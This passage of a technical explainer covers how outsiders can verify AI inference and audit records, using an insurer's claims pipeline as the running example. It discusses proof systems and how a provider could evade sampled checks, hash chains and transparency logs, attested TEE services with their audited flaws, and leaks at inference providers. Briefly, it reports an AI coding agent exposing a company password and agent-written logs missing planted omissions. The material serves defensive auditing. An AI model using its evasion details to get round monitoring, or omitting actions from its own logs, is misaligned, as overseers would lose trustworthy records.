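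More recent systems are faster. Song reports that FlashProve, which other researchers described in 2026, takes about 72 times as much GPU time to handle a 400-billion-parameter model as the ordinary service needs to read the prompt.

Most of these systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one that ran. Their equations work with whole numbers, so the systems round the model's numbers, while the real service uses floating point. The two can disagree when a letter is long or when two candidate tokens score almost equally, and an honest provider then has no valid proof to give. The failure also leaks information, because whether it happens depends on hidden numbers inside the model.

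### How FlashProve-Next works

Song's FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, is an attempt to prove what the real service did without slowing it. It proves only a sample of the work, and compares that with the true floating-point results within a calculated rounding tolerance. For the insurer's letters it would work like this:

1. The provider publishes one commitment to the model. It covers the weights, the number formats, any hidden instructions, the rule and secret key for choosing tokens, and a table of what each part of the computation costs. A one-off proof shows that the weight commitment is well formed.
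2. The insurer sends its request with a nonce, so the provider cannot reuse an old letter and its proof.
3. The normal service writes the letter while added code copies the inputs and outputs of the main operations.
4. The provider commits to these copies with a Merkle tree.
5. A hash of the request, the letter and the commitments determines which operations and tokens the proof must cover. Expensive operations are more likely to come up.
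6. The provider proves that each sampled operation gives the recorded output within the tolerance, using the committed weights, and that each sampled token follows the rule.
7. The insurer checks the proof on an ordinary processor.

The sample has 105 draws from each of three parts: work on the prompt, work on the generated text, and the choice of tokens. Separate draws matter because generating the answer can be a small share of the computation when the prompt is long. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, generation is only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could write the whole answer with a model that uses less compute and barely change the total.

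Song tested complete proofs on small models:

| Model | Draws | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version, consumer GPU | 315 | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, later version, larger GPU | 153 | 570 s | 8.4 MB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, later version, larger GPU | 6 | 273 s | 8.4 MB | 7.2 s |

The run with the 4-billion-parameter model shows that the program can handle a model of that size, but six draws give little security. The 10.1-millisecond check mentioned in the paper's abstract was for a small test circuit. For the 600-million-parameter model, the 570 seconds are about 103 times as long as the answer took to generate. Song suggests proving 1% of responses, chosen after the provider has committed to all of them, which would make proving cost about as much as serving. For the insurer, that means 100 letters a day. If the provider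 used a cheaper model for 1% of letters, the insurer would have a 63% chance each day of catching it.

Copying the data slowed the service by 1% to 13% in tests with the 4-billion-parameter model. With the right settings, the tolerance rejected none of about 1.85 million blocks of honest matrix work from five models. But with a default option in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, some honest results on long prompts were up to 39 times outside the tolerance.

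In a test with 12 draws, the checker accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 forgeries, including one from a model with weights cut to 4 bits. Song also checked much of the security argument with the proof checker Lean. The Lean proofs do not yet cover some of the underlying cryptography, or the link between the security argument and the program that builds the proofs.

### The threshold of one half

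FlashProve-Next guarantees only that the share of bad computation is below a public threshold, which is one half by default. Song acknowledges that a provider could therefore leave out almost half of the computation in each part of every letter, or swap almost half of the tokens it generates, and its proofs would still pass.

If the records were sampled once and fairly, and the provider had skipped 49% of one part, the chance that all 105 draws missed the gaps would be 0.51^105, or about 2 in 10^31. But the provider draws the sample itself, by hashing its own records. It can change a random number in its commitment and hash again until the sample misses everything it skipped. A provider that skipped 10% would need about 64,000 attempts, which is little work for a computer. Song therefore assumes up to 2^64 attempts over the life of the service. At a threshold of one half, the chance that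 any of them succeeds is below one in a trillion.

In another mode, the insurer takes this power away by supplying the randomness. It reveals the random seed that determines the sample only after the provider has sent a hash of its records. This mode uses 51 draws for each part, and a provider that skipped 10% of one part would pass about once in 215 letters. The insurer must keep the hash, or the provider could start again with new records.

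Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the number of draws from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Song defends the 50% default, arguing that the usual ways to save money alter most of the computation. Routing a request to a smaller model makes all of the computation wrong. Cutting the weights to 8 bits affected 68.1% of the computation, or all of it when the method also counted the steps that depend on the altered ones.

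That reasoning covers a provider that wants to save money, but it does not help much against someone who wants to change the meaning of a letter. Changing "approved" to "refused" might alter only one token in a 300-token letter. With 51 draws, the insurer would have a 16% chance of catching it, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. With very long prompts, a provider can also ignore the least relevant parts and stay within the tolerance. In a worst-case estimate, this saved 12–15% of the computation at 4,096 tokens and more than half at 32,768. The saving at 32,768 tokens fell to roughly a third if the provider also recorded one extra number per step.

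A valid proof also identifies the model only by its commitment and does not show that the model is any good. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a model that looks large but whose weights make most of the computation trivial. The insurer would have to test the model's letters once and then require the same commitment in later proofs, which would at least prevent the provider from quietly replacing the model.

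### The methods compared

| Method | What the checker needs | Cost | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running 300 of 10,000 claims | Weights, inputs, a GPU | 3% more computing | Rare alterations |
| TOPLOC | Weights, inputs, answers, a large GPU | 81 ms per check for a 13-billion-parameter model | Changes that barely affect the final layer |
| EigenAI | Weights, inputs, the same type of GPU | 2–5% slower matrix work, plus re-runs | Rare alterations |
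| Refereed checking | Two servers, one of them honest | Twice the computing, plus repeatable arithmetic | Two servers that cheat alike |
| TensorCommitments | Weights, no GPU | 0.97% more time for the server, 12 ms for the checker | Changes in unchecked layers or within the tolerance |
| Random paths | A commitment to the weights | Milliseconds to prove | Small changes and similar models |
| AFTUNE | A TEE at the provider | 4–15% more time, 6–27 s per check | Forged TEE evidence, small changes in 16-bit arithmetic |
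| zkLLM | A commitment to the weights | 803 s to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model | Nothing in the computation it proves |
| FlashProve-Next | A commitment to the model | 570 s to prove for a 600-million-parameter model | Up to just under half the computation, single altered words |

For the laptop and rented-server stages, re-running a sample is the obvious choice, since the insurer has the weights and the models are small enough. With a shared seed, the insurer can also check the models' choice of words. For the letters, no method is yet both workable at full scale and independent of the provider's hardware. AFTUNE is the most practical, if the provider agrees to it. Reading the letters before they go out may protect customers better, because a person can notice a refusal that contradicts the decision on file.

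### A correct run on a false input

Every method in the table tests whether an output follows from an input. If an employee changes the plumber's invoice from 400 to 4,000 before the laptop model reads it, the model will correctly summarise an invoice for 4,000. Re-running the model on the altered file would confirm that the summary follows from it, as would a perfect zero-knowledge proof, so neither would detect the change.

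The insurer can narrow this gap by having customers send their claims directly to its server. It can re-run the laptop model on its own copy of a claim, and an invoice the employee altered will produce a different summary. It should also check that the rented server received the summary the laptop produced, because the payout model can run correctly on an altered summary. These checks won't catch an invoice that was false when the customer sent it, and the insurer cannot sample a run that nobody reported.

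## Records made on devices an organisation does not control

A customer whose burst-pipe claim was refused may complain a year later, when the employee has a new laptop and the GPU company has updated its servers. The insurer will have to explain the decision from its records, some of which were made on machines it does not control.

### What an auditor needs

To reconstruct the payout estimate for one claim, an auditor needs seven things:

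| Item | What the insurer would keep | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The claim summary and its hash | Nobody can re-run the model without it |
| Model and version | The hash of the weights file | One name can cover several versions |
| Settings | Instructions, seed, number format, software version | An honest re-run can differ without them |
| Output | The estimate | It is the thing in dispute |
| Time | When the request left and when the answer came back | It shows which rules applied |
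| Machine | The Chip ID from the attestation evidence | It links the run to a registered server |
| Evidence accepted | The signed report, certificates, revocation lists and approved values | It shows what the insurer knew that day |

The insurer needs the evidence because Intel may have revoked a certificate since then, and the approved values will have changed with every update. Without the original files, an auditor could not tell a careless decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly.

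Some compliance guides also advise recording who authorised the action and how sensitive the data is, according to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026). They recommend writing the record when the event happens, because a record reconstructed at the end of the job depends on what the software has retained.

When several organisations share a task, someone has to make their records fit together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this job to the operator of the software that coordinates the agents. In the claims pipeline, that is the insurer, whose server passes each claim from one stage to the next.

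### A chain of hashes

A common way to protect a log is to link its entries with hashes. Each entry e_i gets a value

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

where H is a hash function and h_0 is a fixed starting value. As with the registers of a TDX server, every value depends on all the entries before it.

Simple arithmetic can stand in for the hash function to show the effect. Starting from 0, each new value is 7 times the previous value plus the new entry, reduced to its remainder after division by 1,009. Anyone could forge this version, unlike SHA-256. In this example, a laptop's log holds the amounts on three invoices, including 400 for the burst pipe.

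| What happened | Entries | Chain values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250, 400, 600 | 250, 132, 515 |
| Someone changed 400 to 4,000 | 250, 4,000, 600 | 250, 705, 490 |
| Someone removed the last entry | 250, 400 | 250, 132 |
| The laptop never logged the burst pipe | 250, 600 | 250, 332 |

If the insurer already holds the value 515, it will notice the edit, because the altered log ends in 490. The insurer has to keep its copy of 515 somewhere the employee cannot reach, because an employee who administers the laptop can recalculate the whole chain and can probably get the laptop to sign it again.

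The other failures leave an internally consistent chain. A log that stops at 132 is what a laptop working correctly would have produced after two claims. The log that omits the burst pipe is also consistent. If the employee had typed 4,000 in the first place, the chain would end in 490 and there would be no edit to find.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains with outside anchoring for AI agents, explicitly does not aim to ensure that records are complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which the software running an agent kept a hash-chained log of its own activity. The researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications, and the chain flagged none of them. A log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

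### Noticing that an entry is missing

The insurer's server can issue a new random number with each claim, require the laptop to include it in the log entry, and keep a list of numbers not yet returned, so that an unreported claim stays on the list. An ordinary claim number would reveal the omission too, but an employee might guess it and prepare an entry in advance. The random number also limits how far anyone can falsify the time, because the laptop must have made the entry after the server issued the number and before the entry arrived.

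The method fails for work the server does not know about. An employee could run the model on a claim five times and report only the summary that suits them.

Some security chips, including the TPM in Windows laptops, can help reveal missing log entries by keeping a counter that software can raise but never lower. If the chip signs each log entry together with the next counter value, a log that jumps from 7 to 9 is missing an entry. To check whether the last entry is missing, the insurer sends a random number and asks the chip to sign it together with the counter's current value. If the counter is at 9 and the log ends at 8, one entry is missing.

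*HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording the work of several AI agents, numbers the entries on each channel in this way. Separate programs called witnesses record every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and task handover, and sign the entries with keys held in a TEE. A gap in the numbers shows that an entry is missing, but only on channels that a witness monitors. The employee on the laptop could still run a second copy of the model in a program that never uses the chip to sign anything.

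Software bugs can also cause gaps. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that when two programs wrote to the same log file at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error, and with eight programs, 31.32% did. An insurer that treated every gap as fraud would accuse people whose software had a bug, but if it ignored gaps, a dishonest employee could remove records and blame the bug. The insurer needs to fix such faults before it relies on the numbering.

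### Records written by someone else

A more general test is to compare the laptop's log with a record that someone else keeps. Zhao describes a hypothetical company whose AI agent sends emails. Its policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends any attachment outside the company. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

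One email appears in all three records with the same recipient and attachment, so it followed the policy. For another, the agent's chat window logged that the user had confirmed, but the authorisation server's complete log contains no approval. That email disproves the company's claim that a person approves everything. A third email has no approval on record, but the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so the auditor cannot tell whether anyone approved it. Finally, the gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three, although it was signed and its hash chain was intact. The auditor cannot conclude that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account.

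Zhao also proves that an auditor who reads only the agent's records can never confirm that every action followed the policy. An agent that follows the policy and logs every action can produce the same log as one that also breaks the policy once and leaves that out. The auditor has to give the same verdict in both cases, so "confirmed" would be wrong in the second. Signatures and hash chains do not help, because they cover only the entries that exist.

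The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent writer is accurate. The insurer cannot rely on the first assumption, because a false invoice is an invented action. It should therefore check that every laptop entry has a matching claim and every claim has a matching laptop entry.

The insurer has independent records for each stage. Its server has the invoices, if customers send their claims there directly, and a copy of each summary it forwarded to the GPU company. For the letters, the insurer can compare its own count of requests with the count on the provider's monthly bill. The bill is the weakest of these records because it gives only totals and the provider has a financial interest in them.

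### Transparency logs

The insurer may itself be under suspicion. If a customer takes it to court, its server log is only one side's account, and its administrators could have rewritten the log.

A transparency log is a public record where new entries can be added, but nobody can alter or remove existing ones unnoticed. Its operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, the structure of paired hashes that servers use to commit to their internal numbers, and regularly publishes a signed root. Anyone who saved an old root can ask for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the current tree still contains every old entry in the same order.

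To show that one entry is in the tree, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes, called an inclusion proof. For about a million entries, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and doubling the number of entries would add only 32 bytes. The insurer's 30,000 model runs a day would produce about a million entries in five weeks.

The insurer should deposit hashes of its claim records and keep the records private. It needs to add a random value to each record before hashing, because otherwise someone could hash "claim 4821, refused" and "claim 4821, paid" and see which one matched the deposited hash.

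Depositing a record protects it from later changes, but doesn't correct an entry that was already false when the insurer deposited it. Frequent deposits therefore leave less time for tampering before a record is deposited. The log's operator could also show different trees to different people, unless those people compare the roots they received. *Agent Flight Recorder* handles this by anchoring its records on a blockchain. Some cloud AI services also use transparency logs to publish the measurements of their software.

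### Receipts signed by a phone

An employee visiting a flooded house may have no signal, so the phone has to be able to make its record offline. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026), published in April, describes a design for this. The design is meant to prove that AI systems had licences for the web pages they read, but the phone's part would carry over to insurance claims.

The phone creates a signing key in its secure element, or in the main processor's protected area if it has no secure element, and uses key attestation to show that hardware holds the key. Each time the AI agent on the phone reads a licensed page, the phone signs a receipt. The receipt contains a receipt number, the licence transaction number, the time, a hash of the content and the licence terms. If the phone is offline, the app stores its receipts in an encrypted database and later sends them in batches of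 up to 100. If sending fails, the app retries after a second, then waits longer before each new attempt, up to a minute.

The broker, the central service that issues licences, then checks each receipt:

1. It follows the key's certificate chain to Google's root key.
2. It checks whether the secure element or the main processor holds the key.
3. It rejects phones whose start-up protection is unlocked.
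4. It verifies the signature.
5. It looks up the licence transaction in its own ledger and compares the content hash with the one the publisher reported.
6. It rejects receipt numbers it has already seen.

The comparison with the publisher's hash relies on a record the phone did not write, so a phone cannot invent a receipt for a transaction that never took place. The broker also rejects receipts more than seven days old. This gives employees a week to find a signal, but a dishonest employee could use that time to decide which receipts to send. Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot guarantee completeness, and that key attestation does not show whether the app is genuine.

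Google can revoke the key of a compromised phone. New receipts from that phone then fail until it creates new keys and registers again. Receipts that the broker has already accepted remain valid, so one stolen phone does not invalidate a year of records. However, an attacker may have had the key for weeks before Google found out, so an insurer that copied the design should reopen claims from the period before a revocation.

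Aegon is still only a design. Baskaran and colleagues set targets, such as under 100 milliseconds for a signature in the secure element and under 4 kilobytes for a receipt, but have not yet published measurements. They also acknowledge that the broker, which holds the signing key and runs the ledger, has to be trusted. For insurance claims, the broker would presumably be the insurer, so a sceptical customer would want the ledger's roots deposited somewhere else.

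### What desktop agents report

Many employees now use a desktop agent, which can open files and run tools on their laptop. How much of this activity reaches the employer depends on the product, the subscription and the settings, and can change quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic warned that activity in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, did not appear in its audit logs, its data exports or its Compliance API, which customers' compliance staff use to retrieve records. Conversation history stayed on users' computers. Anthropic advised organisations that needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work.

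The Compliance API now covers Cowork and the coding agent Claude Code, in beta and only on the Enterprise plan, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Customers on the Team plan can still use OpenTelemetry, a standard format for streaming event records from software to a monitoring system. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork sends no records this way until an administrator sets a destination, and current versions then leave out content unless a policy on the device enables it.

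| Activity | Compliance API | Event stream, default | Event stream, content on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Full text | No text | Full text |
| Tool calls | Content of web and MCP tools | Duration, success or failure | Also inputs, such as commands |
| Files | Not listed | Folders the user connected | Paths of files touched |
| User's approvals | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

With the default settings, the insurer could learn that the agent had used a tool for two seconds in a session with the claims folder connected, but not which claim it had opened, because the file path would stay on the laptop.

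The coverage also has gaps that an administrator could miss. The content policy applies only to sessions that users start in the desktop app, so sessions from the web or a phone send no content to the event stream. The Compliance API leaves out Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Some older versions of the desktop app send prompt text even when no policy is set. An insurer whose employees had different versions could end up with full text for some and events without text for others.

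Cowork's models run in the cloud, so Anthropic's servers receive each prompt and can keep a second record. No second party can do this when a small model runs entirely on the laptop, the arrangement the insurer chose for privacy.

### Who keeps the provider's copy

Providers want records too, to detect misuse such as cyberattacks. They argue that checking each request and then deleting it is not enough, because some misuse is visible only across many requests and accounts. Regulated customers often object to a provider keeping their data. Anthropic began keeping conversations with its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered customers an alternative.

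Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme that stores conversations in the customer's own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send any warnings to the customer. The customer's staff investigate, so Anthropic's staff need not read any of the data. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are each optional and off until the customer turns them on. By late November the scheme was in beta for enterprise customers, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*.

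OpenAI announced its version, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, summarises the technical guide. When a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule picks it, the system encrypts it and writes it to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of the records but not their contents.

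In both schemes the customer has to trust the provider's software, which still reads every request to answer it. The customer has only the provider's assurance that staff cannot look and that nothing else leaves. There are also legal exceptions, and OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse. According to its documentation, OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer and, in some cases, let staff review flagged content.

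The provider, in turn, has to trust the customer with the evidence. A customer that was misusing the model would hold the records of its own misuse. OpenAI's index offers some protection, since a deleted record should leave an index entry that points to nothing. Under Anthropic's scheme, the customer also has to act on the warnings. It has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

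In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, though appeals and software updates remain hard. OpenAI began testing a service based on confidential computing with a few customers on 25 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026). If customers can check the service's attestation themselves, they will need to take less on trust.

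Neither scheme would help much with the burst-pipe claim. An ordinary refusal letter is unlikely to look like misuse, so OpenAI's system would store it only if the sampling rule picked it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says more generally that Private Safety Processing detects abuse and does not give the enterprise a forensic record, which OpenAI has never claimed it does. The insurer has to save its own letters, along with the requests that produced them.

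### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to keep the logs that they control for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period, and financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires.

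An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed these duties. According to Zhao, Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Article 26 is in the same chapter, on high-risk systems, so the same dates should apply to it.

The burst-pipe pipeline probably falls outside these rules, because Annex III's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, not home claims. The rules would apply if the insurer used a similar pipeline to price health policies.

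A log on an employee's laptop could meet the wording of Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires the system to record events but does not specify where the log must be kept or who must write it. Technical standards may cover more of these details. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

Article 26 is harder to satisfy when the logs are on a laptop. An insurer that issues and manages its laptops would struggle to argue that it does not control the logs on them, so it would have to keep those logs for six months even if an employee lost the laptop or reinstalled its software. The rule is less clear for an employee's own phone. Read literally, the article might not require the insurer to keep a log it could not reach, but the insurer would then have nothing to show a regulator who asked about a decision.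 It would be safer to copy each entry to the insurer's server as soon as the device is online and delete the device's copy later. The records in OpenAI's scheme would expire after 30 days, well short of the required six months.

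## How outsiders inspect attested AI services

The provider of the insurer's letter-writing model might move it into a TEE and offer attestation to every customer. Before sending the burst-pipe claim, the insurer's software would get a fresh, genuine report containing a 48-byte hash. To judge whether the hashed program keeps a copy of the claim, an outsider has to trace the hash back to human-readable code.

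### From a hash to readable code

Five things make this possible:

| What the provider or others supply | What an outsider does with it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Reads how the program treats a prompt | The hash identifies a program that no outsider has seen |
| A repeatable build | Compiles the code and gets the identical file | The running program may differ from the published code |
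| Published fingerprints | Compares the hash of each version with the signed measurement | An outsider cannot match a machine to a version |
| A public log | Looks up what ran on a given day | The provider could run a special version for one customer |
| A reviewer | Judges whether the code does what the provider promised | A flawed program passes all the other checks |

Compiling the same code twice often produces two different files, because the compiler may record the time or pick up a newer library. A repeatable build uses hashes to fix every input, including the compiler, the libraries and the build scripts. Gloria Z (2026) observes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that full repeatability is still unusual. A common substitute is a build service such as GitHub Actions, which compiles the code and signs a statement of which source it used. An outsider who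 relies on that statement trusts GitHub instead of checking the compiled file.

The public log protects against targeting, in which someone who controls the routing of requests sends one customer's prompts to a machine with altered software. If the customer's program accepts only versions in the log, the altered version would have to appear there too, where anyone could ask about it. The log would also help the insurer explain a year-old letter, since the provider will have replaced the software many times since it was written.

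The program that checks the evidence also needs review. Phala's *dstack security update* (2026) describes a flaw in the checking library of dstack, an open-source toolkit for running programs in TEEs. The library did not require proof that an approved quoting enclave had signed the quote, so it might have accepted a quote signed by an unauthorised enclave. Phala made the check mandatory early in 2026.

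Providers of closed models can publish a hash of the weights while keeping the weights themselves secret. Gloria Z suggests that this secrecy may do little harm, because the weights are only numbers that the program multiplies. But the software that runs a leading model may also contain trade secrets, and she doubts that a reviewer could judge it from an incomplete copy.

### What four large services offer

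When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it promised to publish the software image of every production build and list each one in a transparency log. An iPhone will not send data to a server whose software is not in the log. Researchers can run the images on a Mac, and Apple pays those who report serious flaws. It has released source code for only some components, so outsiders can examine the finished software but cannot rebuild all of it from source.

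Google has described the design of Private AI Compute publicly, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed it before the launch in November 2025. NCC Group found that the timing of requests might help someone identify users, and that some flaws could interrupt attestation. It also pointed out that Google owns the hardware and the management system, so users would remain exposed if Google as a whole decided to act against them.

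Meta's Private Processing has had the most informative published audit. The security company Trail of Bits examined the system before launch, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues, eight of them severe. Before sending a message, the user's phone checks the hardware's evidence and the software's fingerprint, according to Code Like Girl's *How WhatsApp Built Cloud AI Without Breaking Its Biggest Promise?*, whose author used to work on privacy at WhatsApp.

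Several of the severe flaws were gaps in what the hash covered. The service loaded some configuration files after the measurement, so a malicious Meta employee could have changed the program's behaviour without changing the hash. The phone also relied on the firmware's report of its own security updates instead of checking AMD's certificate. The evidence contained no nonce, so an attacker who had broken into one server could have reused its report indefinitely.

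Meta fully fixed 16 issues, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed, publishing its reasons. Outsiders still could not fully reproduce the software images. To fix the missing nonce, Meta put a random number from the client's side of the connection into each report, whereas Trail of Bits had recommended a value derived from the whole handshake. The difference matters because Sardar and colleagues still counted Private Processing as vulnerable to a relay attack in November 2026.

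OpenAI's Private Inference, the confidential computing service it began testing in November, gives outsiders the least to inspect so far. OpenAI calls it an alpha version (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The company promises hardware whose security customers can verify independently, but has given no date for a general release. An insurer considering the service should ask for the source code, build instructions, log and audit report, because without them it can use attestation to confirm only that OpenAI is running software of its own choosing.

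### Secrets planted in two million prompts

Most inference providers do not use TEEs, so outsiders have to judge them by what happens to the data. From July to November 2026, HD Moore and colleagues at the security company Dragos sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt had a unique web address and keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that Moore sent each secret to one provider in one request, so anyone who used a secret revealed which request had leaked.

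At least three hosting providers showed signs of a break-in. Thieves took a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tried some within hours, and made tens of thousands of calls with them, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts using the marketplace's ordinary logging tools.

Privacy settings gave little protection. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, a setting under which the provider is not supposed to store prompts. Opening a link is weaker evidence than using a stolen key, because software might follow links automatically while it handles a request. That makes it harder to explain the visits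 that came months later, or the link that turned up in a company's internal chat.

OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that some of the 125 withdrawals were precautionary and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* lists Together AI, Phala and Novita, and reports that Atlas Cloud withdrew its models voluntarily.

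Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a password to the company's code repository, which someone used to download stored samples of customers' prompts. Novita admitted that a routing mistake had sent some requests to the model developer's own service for more than five months. A customer with a zero-retention contract could not have detected either fault from outside.

The insurer could use the same method by sending an invented claim with a unique web address through each stage of its pipeline. A visit to the address would be good evidence that somebody had kept or passed on the claim, but a lack of visits would prove little because a thief may never use what they copy.

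### Phala's unprotected server

Phala's removal is awkward for supporters of TEEs because Phala runs only TEE-based inference. An attacker compromised one of its servers on 21 and 22 October and may have had access until 8 November. Miller reports that the server was running in a developer bypass mode, and that the attacker also had to exploit a weakness in a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. He argues that the TEE should have prevented the theft if it had been used properly.

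Attestation could not detect a server that bypassed it. Valid reports from Phala's other machines would have been accurate, but they were not evidence about the machine that received these prompts. A customer is protected only if its own software sends nothing until the machine that will decrypt the prompt has passed the check. Customers cannot get this protection when they send requests through an ordinary router, because the router handles them in plain text.

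Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that production traffic at Phala was passing through software left in its development mode. In June, a flaw in Phala's cloud interface, one of the systems around its TEEs, had also let someone change some customers' virtual machines, according to the company's *Security incident notice* (2026). Phala's traffic through OpenRouter had been about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and Miller reports none after 11 November.

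### NEAR AI's approved but flawed software

At NEAR AI, another provider of TEE-based inference, the TEE was on and running the approved software, but that software had a flaw. NEAR AI used SGLang, an open-source program that serves models to users, and had not set the password that should protect its administrative functions. A separate mistake in NEAR AI's own proxy, the program that receives requests and passes them to the model, exposed those functions to outsiders. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used both mistakes to run code inside the protected server.

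The attacker could have watched NEAR AI customers' requests on 8 November, including those in confidential mode, according to The Block. They also took account details for about 100 users, and the chats and settings of 18 AI agents on an older system outside the TEE. NEAR AI said of confidential computing, "It does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". Its attestation would have shown the right hash throughout, because exploiting the measured program did not require changing it.

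A company called teemoon, which makes an app that uses NEAR AI, had published reviews of every NEAR AI software image since July. In August it reported that the administrative functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outsiders from reaching them. By its own account, it missed the flaw in the proxy and the fact that one of the functions could run code. Its warning about the password was enough to justify a fix, and it was public for about three months.

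### Venice's reply key

Venice resells private inference from other providers and advertises end-to-end encryption, so only the customer and the protected machine should be able to read a conversation. The customer's software encrypts the prompt with the attested machine's key, and the machine encrypts its answer with the customer's key. But the customer's key travelled outside the encrypted part of the message, in a part that Venice's server rewrote on every request. Someone inside Venice, or an intruder on its server, could therefore have substituted their own key and read the answers.

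Attestation could show that the remote machine was genuine and ran the approved code, but not whose key the machine had been given. The evidence ties the machine's public key to the report, as described for REPORTDATA, but contains nothing to authenticate the customer's public key.

KTibow, a security researcher who traces which companies serve resold models, reported the weakness in November 2026. Four volunteer reviews since March had covered the code in question without finding it. One was Miller's, and two were by Juraj Bednar, who had built his own encryption program for use with Venice. KTibow found a way Venice could read answers, but not evidence that it had done so.

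Miller blames the way such reviews happen. Apart from a 2025 audit of dstack by the security firm zkSecurity, he knows of no professional audit of the software that Phala, NEAR AI and Venice rely on, and none of the providers he knows of offers rewards for finding faults in it. Outsiders found real faults because the code was public, but none of them had the job of checking every path or the authority to delay a release. Meta paid for that job before launch, and far fewer outsiders read its code afterwards. An insurer choosing between providers has reason to ask for a paid audit, public code and a list of unresolved findings.

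### A safety test inside a TEE

Reading code does not show how a model behaves, which takes tests. Testing a closed model raises a problem of trust on each side, since the provider does not want to hand over the weights and the auditor does not want to hand over the questions, which the provider could use to train the model to pass. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, put both inside a TEE. Their protocol works like this:

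1. If the model is too large for the test machine, a TEE makes a compressed copy and signs a record that links the copy's hash to the original's.
2. A new TEE starts and proves what software it is running. The provider sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test code and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an enclosed area from which the code cannot interfere with the rest of the system. It signs the overall score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the result in a transparency log.
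4. When a customer later sends a prompt, another TEE checks that the model it has loaded matches the one in the log. It returns the answer with a signature.

That last signature covers

H(model) ‖ prompt ‖ answer ‖ score

so the insurer could keep it as evidence that the model behind a particular letter had received a particular score. The insurer could also act as the auditor and write a secret test from old claims, with the correct decision for each.

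The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE without a GPU, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its weights reduced to 4 bits each. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations.

| Measure | TEE | Similar processor without a TEE | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
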